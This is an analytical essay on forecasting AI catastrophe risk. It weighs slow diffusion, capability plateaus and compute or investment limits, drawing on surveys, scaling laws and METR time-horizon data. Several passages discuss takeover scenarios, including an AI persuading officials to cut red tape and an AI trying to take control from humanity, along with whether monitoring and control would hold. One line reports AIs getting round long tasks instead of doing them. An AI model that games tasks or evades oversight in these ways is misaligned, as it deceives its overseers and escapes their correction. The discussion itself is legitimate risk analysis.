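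*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts much of the essay's account of diffusion but argues that it settles very little. Slow adoption, the critique says, is a fact about institutions and doesn't show what the technology will eventually do to the people who adopt it. This is a fair objection to the word "normal", since a slow change can still be enormous. It is a weaker objection to a low estimate of catastrophe, because people can respond to a gradual change in ways they can't respond to a sudden one.

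### Danger without wide adoption

The most serious objection is to the premise that AI must spread widely before it can cause a catastrophe. One laboratory's excellent model might be enough to cause a disaster. Wide adoption does seem necessary for most of the benefits of AI, since a country doesn't become richer just because one laboratory has such a model.

The AI Futures Project describes one way this could happen, in which only the AI companies, the government and the armed forces need to adopt AI quickly. The companies adopt it first, because they face little regulation, know the technology best, and can use a new model as soon as it works. Their models help to build better models, which speed up the research further. Soon a company has a system far more capable than any human researcher, while most hospitals and law firms are still learning to use older ones. The system can then help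 to remove the obstacles that slowed everyone else, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. On this account, surveying ordinary workplaces is a poor way to learn about the danger, because they play almost no part in it.

Some evidence supports the early steps. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has written about 90% of its own code. The AI Futures Project points to $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025, and to a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. This evidence shows that the groups in the scenario are adopting AI without waiting for the rest of the economy, but it doesn't show that AI can improve itself without people or that armed forces have given it control of anything important.

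Attackers are another group that can move quickly. An organisation that wants to use AI may need legal approval, staff training and a way to correct mistakes, while a criminal or terrorist needs a capable model and a target. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They say their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

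That concession makes slow diffusion a much weaker reason for a low estimate. Slow diffusion may even increase the risk from misuse in the short run, since a hospital that is slow to adopt AI is also slow to adopt AI defences. A forecaster can still think that misuse is unlikely to kill 10% of humanity, but needs to argue this from facts about weapons, biology and computer security, because how quickly professions such as accounting adopt AI has almost no bearing on it.

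### Power, control and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their reply to the laboratory scenario by distinguishing intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. People today have far more power than their distant ancestors, although their genes are almost identical, because they have better technology and institutions. A brilliant system in a data centre would likewise need money, machinery, information and permission before it could do much. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2025 that AI research done by AI would not lead to superintelligence. They argue that a system can't remove external limits by improving its own design.

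They add that in many fields people already perform close to the best possible level, because so much depends on chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project answers that nothing fixes the limit at the human level, and notes that forecasting has improved greatly since the 1980s. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of protein structures, where human accuracy levelled off at about 40% and DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The critique also points out that powerful people who aren't brilliant scientists hire people who are, and that an AI could hire people too.

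The distinction between intelligence and power works well against the idea that a clever enough system could cure every disease in a year, since clinical trials would still take time. It is less convincing for attacks through computer networks, where finding a flaw in someone's software may be enough to gain access. The electricity example also leaves out the difference between building and destroying. Factories needed decades to benefit from motors because buildings, workers and machines all had to change together, but an attacker may need only one part of a system to fail in order to break it.

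"AI as Normal Technology" relies mainly on control to deal with AI that escapes its owners. It argues that people can keep AI in check by auditing it, monitoring it and limiting its access, even without making sure its goals are good, and that this doesn't look especially hard. The AI Futures Project agrees that such methods are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, but doubts that they would work on much more capable AI. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and slow adoption elsewhere in the economy doesn't help settle that question.

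For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that restricting access to powerful models would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They instead prefer defences that work whatever tool the attacker uses. Automated programs that anyone could download have been finding software flaws faster than any person for years, yet they became mainly a tool for defenders, who had better access to their own systems. In biology, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, since an attacker needs equipment and practical skill as well as instructions.

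The authors acknowledge that this did not go smoothly in the past. They recall when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. The internet survived because people could recover from the early attacks and learn from them. That record supports a low estimate of catastrophe from cyberattacks better than it does for engineered diseases, where the first serious failure might kill a great many people. For diseases, the better argument is that making and releasing one is difficult in practice, which would hold even if AI spread quickly.

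### The position in November 2026

By November 2026, the view had changed in emphasis. Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL) and said they expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think people and organisations will limit how fast society changes.

The clearest shift concerns AI that automates AI research. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said they hardly discussed this possibility because outside obstacles would prevent it from producing superintelligence, and the field was nowhere close to it anyway. In 2026, measuring progress towards it became the first item on STABL's research agenda. The group has tested whether AI agents can do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote. The group plans to repeat the tests with newer models, partly to get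 an early warning. It now watches for this central step in the AI Futures Project's forecast, though it hasn't adopted the forecast itself.

Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some of the obstacles that slow AI down. Clinical trials, for example, take years, which is a reason to doubt that AI will soon cure most diseases. STABL goes on to consider whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. Kapoor and colleagues want similar reforms elsewhere. This is awkward for forecasters who count on slow diffusion for safety, since some of the delay comes from failings that the best-known advocates of the slow-diffusion view hope to correct. These advocates also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, so by their own account society is not yet making good use of the delay.

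### Users, working hours and productivity

People have adopted AI quickly but mostly use it lightly. The essay relied on an August 2024 study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those ranges imply that people were about 25% more productive in the hours when they used AI. If people used AI in half of all working hours with the same benefit, productivity would rise by about 12.5%. Spread over ten years, this would add a little over one percentage point a year to growth, which is large by recent standards but would hardly transform the world.

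Later surveys show more use but a similar pattern. Gallup found that half of US workers had used AI at work by the last quarter of 2025, but only 13% of respondents used it every day. Pew Research Center reported in September 2025 that 21% of workers said they used AI for at least some of their work. The surveys asked different questions, so a person who had tried a chatbot once at work could count in Gallup's figure but not in Pew's.

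Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer, after adjusting for hours of use and the high price of early computers. Critics dispute the comparison and what the figures measure. *AI is Not Normal Technology* compares AI instead with smartphones, search engines and social media, which took years rather than decades to catch on, and objects that household surveys leave out much of the AI that firms run automatically. The AI Futures Project adds that time spent is a poor guide to importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. These are reasonable objections to the hours figure, but they don't show that AI has already changed how most organisations work.

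National economic statistics have barely changed. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) noted in May that US growth was average and unemployment was under 5%, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that we should stop training them immediately. The IMF described AI's contribution to productivity as modest at the end of 2025.

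Employment among younger workers shows some signs of change. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) review a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something other than AI may have caused it. Other research found that the overall mix of US occupations had remained broadly stable.

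It is also unclear whether any boost to productivity will last. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. Light bulbs raised productivity growth only while people were installing them. Dynamos and microscopes had longer-lasting effects because they led to further inventions. If AI is like the microscope, its most important effects would begin in research and appear late in national statistics.

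### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen to the US economy if capabilities rose much faster. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Respondents forecast growth, employment and inequality for 2030 and 2050, first without assuming any scenario and then under each of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030.

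In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The organisers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or practical difficulties might delay its use.

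On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Taking all three scenarios into account, the median forecast for annual growth was 2.5% in every group, compared with about 1.7% in official and private long-run forecasts. Under the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of only 3.5% and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050. Experts across the survey forecast the same fall and attributed about half of it, or roughly ten million lost jobs, to AI.

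An extra percentage point of annual growth would make the economy about a quarter larger after 24 years, but that is a small effect for AI that does years of research in days. Karger and colleagues cite work by Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can substitute broadly for human labour. The survey's economists disagreed more about the rapid scenario than in their overall forecasts. Most of the experts' long-run disagreement concerned how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less of it concerned how soon such AI would arrive.

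The survey shows that belief in slow diffusion is common among economists, even when they are told to assume extremely capable AI, but it is weaker evidence that the belief is true. The economists justified their forecasts partly with adoption lags and the history of earlier general-purpose technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same history, so both groups could be wrong for the same reason if AI differs from those technologies in ways that affect how fast it spreads.

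Fast adoption with little effect on GDP fits the economic part of the normal-technology view quite well. It is some evidence against the idea that individuals are slow to take up new tools, but very little against the claim that organisations are slow to change. These figures can't show that the view is right, though, because its opponents would expect much the same at this stage. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), a joint statement by the two camps, agrees that AI would mostly behave like a normal tool until a strong form of AGI arrived. The camps differ about what happens after that.

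Modest growth would be only limited reassurance, even if the economists are right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on major risks, experts considered a similar rapid scenario and put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. The two surveys had different respondents, so their results can't be combined exactly. But it is consistent to expect both 3.5% growth and a 10% risk from the same AI, because growth depends on what millions of firms do with it, while a catastrophe might depend on only a few.

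## A plateau in capabilities

A plateau would limit what AI can do, so it would protect against catastrophe more strongly than slow diffusion, which limits only how quickly people put AI to use. If no system ever becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it hardly matters how fast companies adopt AI or how well governments defend against it.

To justify a low estimate for 2100 on the grounds that AI is "hitting a wall", a forecaster also has to believe that progress will stop, or nearly stop, below the dangerous level and won't restart for most of the century.

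Progress would have to slow by more than a factor of ten to "nearly stop." The length of software task that AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months. If it doubled every 40 months instead, the slowdown would shock the industry, but the length would still double more than twenty times before 2100, enough to multiply it by over a million.

Nobody knows what level of capability would be dangerous, and it probably differs between routes to catastrophe. Helping a small group to make a pathogen may take less ability than running an economy without people. After progress stopped, people would also keep finding new uses for the last models, running more copies and connecting them to better tools. To avoid catastrophe, capabilities would therefore have to stop some way below the dangerous level. The range where they could stop has narrowed since 2022, when a forecaster could place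 the plateau almost anywhere above the level of a clumsy chatbot. As of December 2026, it has to lie above systems that have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and below systems that could help to kill hundreds of millions of people.

### Diminishing returns and scaling laws

One argument for a plateau is that each increase in the size of AI models brings a smaller gain. Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text, called a token. The model's *loss* measures how wrong those predictions are on average. In 2020 a team at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as developers add text, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. This regularity is a *scaling law*. A DeepMind team fitted an influential version in 2022:

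L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A and B are constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. The team estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. With those values, making the model ten times larger cuts the second term to a little under half, and using ten times as much text cuts the third to a little over half. Computation grows roughly in proportion to N times D, so halving the avoidable loss takes about a hundred times as much computation.

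The law therefore implies diminishing returns. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022, is the best-known advocate of the view that these will stall the field. He argues that larger models will keep making confident mistakes. The smooth law can't refute him, because it describes average error on text and he is talking about abilities, but it also gives him little support.

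A small fall in average loss can accompany a large change in ability. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy, and a model learns to predict them early in training. Later improvements may come from a few hard tokens, such as those in the next line of a proof. Small gains in accuracy matter even more on long tasks. Suppose a single uncorrected mistake ruins a task. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693. Each tenfold cut in the error rate may require far more resources than the last, but it still lets the AI complete tasks about ten times longer.

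Loss could also keep falling while a model learned little except more facts and a better prose style. The scaling law also covers only training on text, whereas much of the recent improvement has come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it used a small part of their computing power, but once it uses a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total. That is a good reason to expect progress to slow at some point, but progress would halt only if money, chips or electricity ran short.

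### Exhausted data and missing ingredients

A second argument for a plateau is that the supply of training text is limited. In the formula, if D is fixed, the third term stays the same however large the model becomes. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument that December, when he compared training text to a fossil fuel and pointed out that there is only one internet. He predicted that this kind of training would end, but expected other methods to take over.

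Reinforcement learning has turned out to be one way around a shortage of training text. If a computer can check an answer, a model can attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that pass, so it produces its own training material. The shortage therefore hasn't stopped progress in programming or mathematics, but it may matter much more in work that is hard to check.

Other sceptics think that current systems lack something no amount of scale will supply. Yann LeCun, whose estimate of AI risk is among the lowest on record, thinks they lack a *world model*, an internal picture of how things behave that lets a system predict the results of its actions. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which is trying to build one. Another candidate is *continual learning*. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can't get better at a job with experience,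 as a new employee does, except by keeping notes. Marcus emphasises reliability, which he thinks will require combining today's networks with explicit symbolic reasoning.

A recent result on ARC-AGI-3 bears on whether these systems can learn anything new. The test puts an AI into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules by playing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model of that name, reports a score of 99.9%. This answers only part of the objection, because learning a game in one sitting is very different from learning a job over a year.

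LeCun may well be right that today's AI is missing something, but his view is poor support for an estimate that runs to 2100, because somebody may find the missing piece. His own company exists to find it. If it succeeds, a pause of some years would be followed by a more capable kind of AI.

Doubts of this kind were common in March 2025, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of researchers. About three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it came before nearly all the results below. Its question was also about AGI, a much higher bar than continued improvement, so a researcher could doubt that scaling leads to AGI and still expect decades of progress.

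### Time horizons

If AI were nearing a plateau, measurements of its abilities ought to show shrinking gains. The best-known measurement is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task six times. For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

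p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β is a new constant that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of succeeding.

GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI has an even chance at every two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the AI can work unattended for two hours.

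In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon of AI models had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record, and about every 131 days for models released since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a later fit that gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 104 to 158, and puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, at about 12 hours. By May the models had shown no sign of a plateau, but when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that the newest models couldn't do.

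METR has since built a harder test. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results that included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

Critics have found more fault with the individual horizons than with the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The data are thinnest for long tasks, where only 5 of the 31 in the January version had measured human times. Reviewers also judged that in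 at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours, the AI had got round the task instead of doing it.

Equal multiples of task length also don't add equal difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for an AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty climbs steadily after that. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons below 30 minutes may have come from the way they are measured. However, the leading models passed 30 minutes long ago, and their horizons kept growing.

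Other measurements suggest that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible trends by how well each predicted the performance of later models from that of earlier ones. On three of four measures (a general index of capabilities, METR's time horizons and a group of mathematics tests), the best fit used separate lines for older models and for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, a machine-learning test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, progress continued at its old pace. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies had not trained their models for such conditions.

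The most direct evidence about diminishing returns comes from inside Anthropic, where METR studied how much AI was speeding up research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't fully judge these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz finds the conclusions convincing but accepts that someone looking only at public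 models could see one jump and an otherwise steady pace.

A steady pace of progress would still count against the plateau view, but the trends can't rule out a plateau that begins in, say, 2029. An S-shaped curve, which rises and then levels off, looks like an exponential at first. METR points out that fitting an S-shaped curve to the data so far would be almost meaningless, because tiny changes in the data would produce very different ceilings.

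### Open problems in mathematics

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people were mocking language models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in a few months, which djbinder regards as unprecedented in the history of science.

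OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on a single day in October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that about 63% of these were full solutions and 27% solved special cases. Across all the results, 42% had complete computer-checked proofs. Each result took, on average, about three hours of the computing available to an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscriber, which they estimate very roughly would cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so its model produced results for about one in eleven.

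These results are hard to reconcile with a plateau at the level of existing human knowledge. The training text can't have contained the solutions, because nobody had found them. The systems also did more than search for counterexamples, which a fast computer might do without much insight. Counterexamples made up only 21% of OpenAI's results.

However, machines can check answers more completely in mathematics than in any other field, and people had already chosen these problems and stated them exactly. A forecaster can therefore accept all of the proofs and still expect AI to stall on work that is less clearly defined and harder to check.

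### Open-ended research and real work

The best evidence for such a stall comes from AI research, where an agent has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to answer each question. The original authors then marked the agent's two papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

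The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like the authors' own. They chose evidence poorly and misjudged when to start again. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, often for faults that the human reviewers later raised, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the work. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

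Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. But the sample was only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question.

Tests with other designs had similar results. The company Prime Intellect had agents without internet access compete to improve the training of a small model. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ideas all resembled published ones. For METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

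AI also falls short at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models that lead its general index of capabilities.

None of these tests shows that progress on open-ended work has stopped, because each measures performance at only one point in time. If anything, the large differences between models are a reason to expect more improvement. Prime Intellect found that models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, both of which are matters of judgement. If judgement had reached a firm limit, the best models would probably all be close to it.

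### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor and colleagues go further and describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which is easy to get when a program either runs or crashes, but hard to get when the question is whether a research direction was worth a year's work. Companies will therefore improve checkable skills faster, and the gap will widen unless those improvements carry over to open-ended tasks.

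The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, offers the closest thing to a measurement. He used data OpenAI and Google have published on the tasks their models complete in the companies' own research, and compared the length of task completed at 80% success (the "horizon") with what METR's trend would imply for the same models. The implied horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he extrapolates a horizon of nearly 27 hours, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so the horizon on real tasks would be about 12 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

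Naam makes a strong case that benchmark horizons exaggerate what AI can do in a real workplace. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that models do much worse when people judge the whole result. His case that the gap is widening is weaker, because it covers only a few months and compares real use with an extrapolation from another index, not with new METR measurements. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hold down the success rate even if the models were getting better at everything. The internal horizon did grow, and although slow growth on messy work contradicts the fastest forecasts, it isn't a plateau.

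If the gap is real and lasting, AI will stall at open-ended work but keep improving at work that can be checked. This partial plateau is the most defensible version of the claim in late 2026. It would limit how much AI could speed up research. If people still had to do a fifth of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research could go at most five times faster. Research could still go several times faster, with people supplying the judgement and AI running the experiments. Something like this may already be happening. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but its investigators concluded that AI had roughly doubled Anthropic's rate of progress.

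A forecaster who expects a partial plateau also has a reason to lower an estimate of AI takeover, but much less reason to lower an estimate of deaths from misuse. An AI that tried to take control from humanity would have to plan for years against opponents who adapt, with no automatic check on whether the plan was working. Poor judgement about dead ends would be a serious handicap. Breaking into a computer system is much closer to the tasks that AI already does well, because the attacker finds out immediately whether an attempt has worked. Criminals or governments could also supply the judgement that the AI lacked.

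### What a plateau would buy

A full plateau that lasted until 2100 would remove nearly all the risk this century from more capable AI. But a forecaster has to be very confident of a plateau for it to justify a low estimate. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% without a plateau and at zero with one would need to be 90% sure of the plateau to reach an overall estimate of 1%.

A plateau of ten years would lower the risk much less. If dangerous AI arrived in 2035 and then carried a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk by 2100 would be about 12%. Delaying its arrival until 2045 would lower the total to about 10%. If the danger lay mostly in the first few years after such AI arrived, the delay would postpone those years without making them safer.

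A pause would also give people time to prepare, but a long run of disappointing models would make the danger seem less urgent, and funding for safety research could fall as enthusiasm for AI faded. Better chips might keep accumulating in the meantime, and once someone found what was missing, developers could use it at enormous scale almost immediately. Progress after the pause might then be faster than it would have been without one.

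AI research stalled in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, when confidence and funding collapsed, and it recovered within about a decade each time. Those episodes make another pause easy to imagine, but they are poor evidence for a permanent one. A ten-year pause would only postpone the risk to later in the century. Removing the risk would require an obstacle that no new idea could overcome for more than seventy years, and none of the usual arguments for a plateau identifies one.

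## A halt in investment, chips or power

AI could also stop improving because companies lack the money, chips or electricity to build larger models. A forecaster can expect this without finding any flaw in current methods, because larger models might still perform better if companies could build them.

The argument is that AI's abilities will grow more slowly once its computing power, or *compute*, does. AI has improved while companies multiplied its compute several times over every year. Spending can't keep up with that for long, because it would soon exceed everything the world produces. That limit is close to certain, but how far progress would slow, and for how long, is much less clear.

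### How many more years the trend can run

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Higher spending explains more of this growth than better chips do. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Companies have also trained models for longer, but Epoch AI expects training runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, and runs longer than that make little economic sense.

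The leading companies have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15–20% of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025. If two companies started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the total.

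Capital spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. The table shows how many years spending would take to reach larger shares of world output, starting from 1% and assuming that chips keep improving by 49% a year.

| Yearly growth in new compute | Yearly growth in spending | Years to 3% of world output | Years to 5% | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
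| 2.5-fold (AI chips sold worldwide) | 1.7-fold | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 4-fold (OpenAI's recent growth) | 2.7-fold | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 5-fold (training of leading models) | 3.4-fold | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

Growth in world output would add only a few months to these figures. If spending reaches 1% of world output in 2027 and then grows as fast as chip sales do now, it would reach 5% in 2030, about twice what the world spends on its armed forces. If it quadrupled each year instead, it would reach 5% in 2028.

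Epoch AI concludes that compute can't keep growing at the leading companies' recent rate unless AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. That exception is a problem for anyone who relies on the limit for safety, because the limit on spending weakens as AI becomes more powerful. If AI could do most human work, the economy might grow fast enough to pay for far more chips, and investors would have good reason to buy them.

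### Electricity, chips and memory

Physical shortages could end the growth in training compute before investors stop funding it. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined four possible limits on fourfold yearly growth: electricity, chip production, training data and unavoidable delays within a training run. Electricity and chips looked like the biggest obstacles, as The Decoder reported, but the study found that a model trained with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 would be possible in 2030. A 2025 follow-up, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, again concluded that the trends could continue until 2030. It listed a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

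The 2024 study estimated that by 2030 a training run could draw 1 to 5 gigawatts at one site, or 2 to 45 gigawatts if spread over several. A gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes. In April 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. If so, developers would probably have to spread the largest training runs across several sites.

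By late 2026 the largest sites were approaching one gigawatt. Companies can build a data centre of that size in about two years, so power for 2029 mostly depends on projects that start by 2027. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record-holder, in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Unless someone builds a larger site first, the record would then be growing more slowly than it has since 2024.

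Electricity therefore looks more like a source of delay and expense than a barrier. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and servers, rather than power, are the largest part of the total cost of owning it. At that price, 9 gigawatts would cost about $340 billion, well above the $200 billion in the 2025 extrapolation.

Memory has become a tighter constraint than it seemed in 2024. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. This memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Three companies dominate the memory market. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports the broker Jefferies' view that shortages have given them unprecedented power over prices.

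Chip production is still growing quickly. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the chip designer Broadcom doubled the compute of the AI chips it shipped for Google's TPU line, to the equivalent of two million H100s. The 2.5-fold yearly growth in the table already reflects the memory shortage. A worse shortage could slow growth further, but high prices give memory makers a strong reason to build more factories.

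These limits and the expected shortage of training text seem unlikely to stop growth in compute by 2030. But they make each further increase slower and more expensive, so continued growth depends largely on how long investors will keep paying.

### Can the companies pay?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The technology commentator Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their total planned spending for the whole year at $720–740 billion and thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

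The companies can no longer pay for such growth out of their earnings. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The Next Web (2026) cites an estimate from Epoch AI that capital spending by the largest cloud companies is growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by about 23%. If the two were equal in late 2026 and kept growing at those rates, capital spending would be nearly twice operating cash flow by late 2028.

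Investors have covered the difference so far. By June, those four companies and Oracle had raised $255 billion in 2026 by selling bonds and shares, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes the filing that Anthropic published on November 2 before selling shares to the public. The company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure.

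Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing. Competition may make that harder. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

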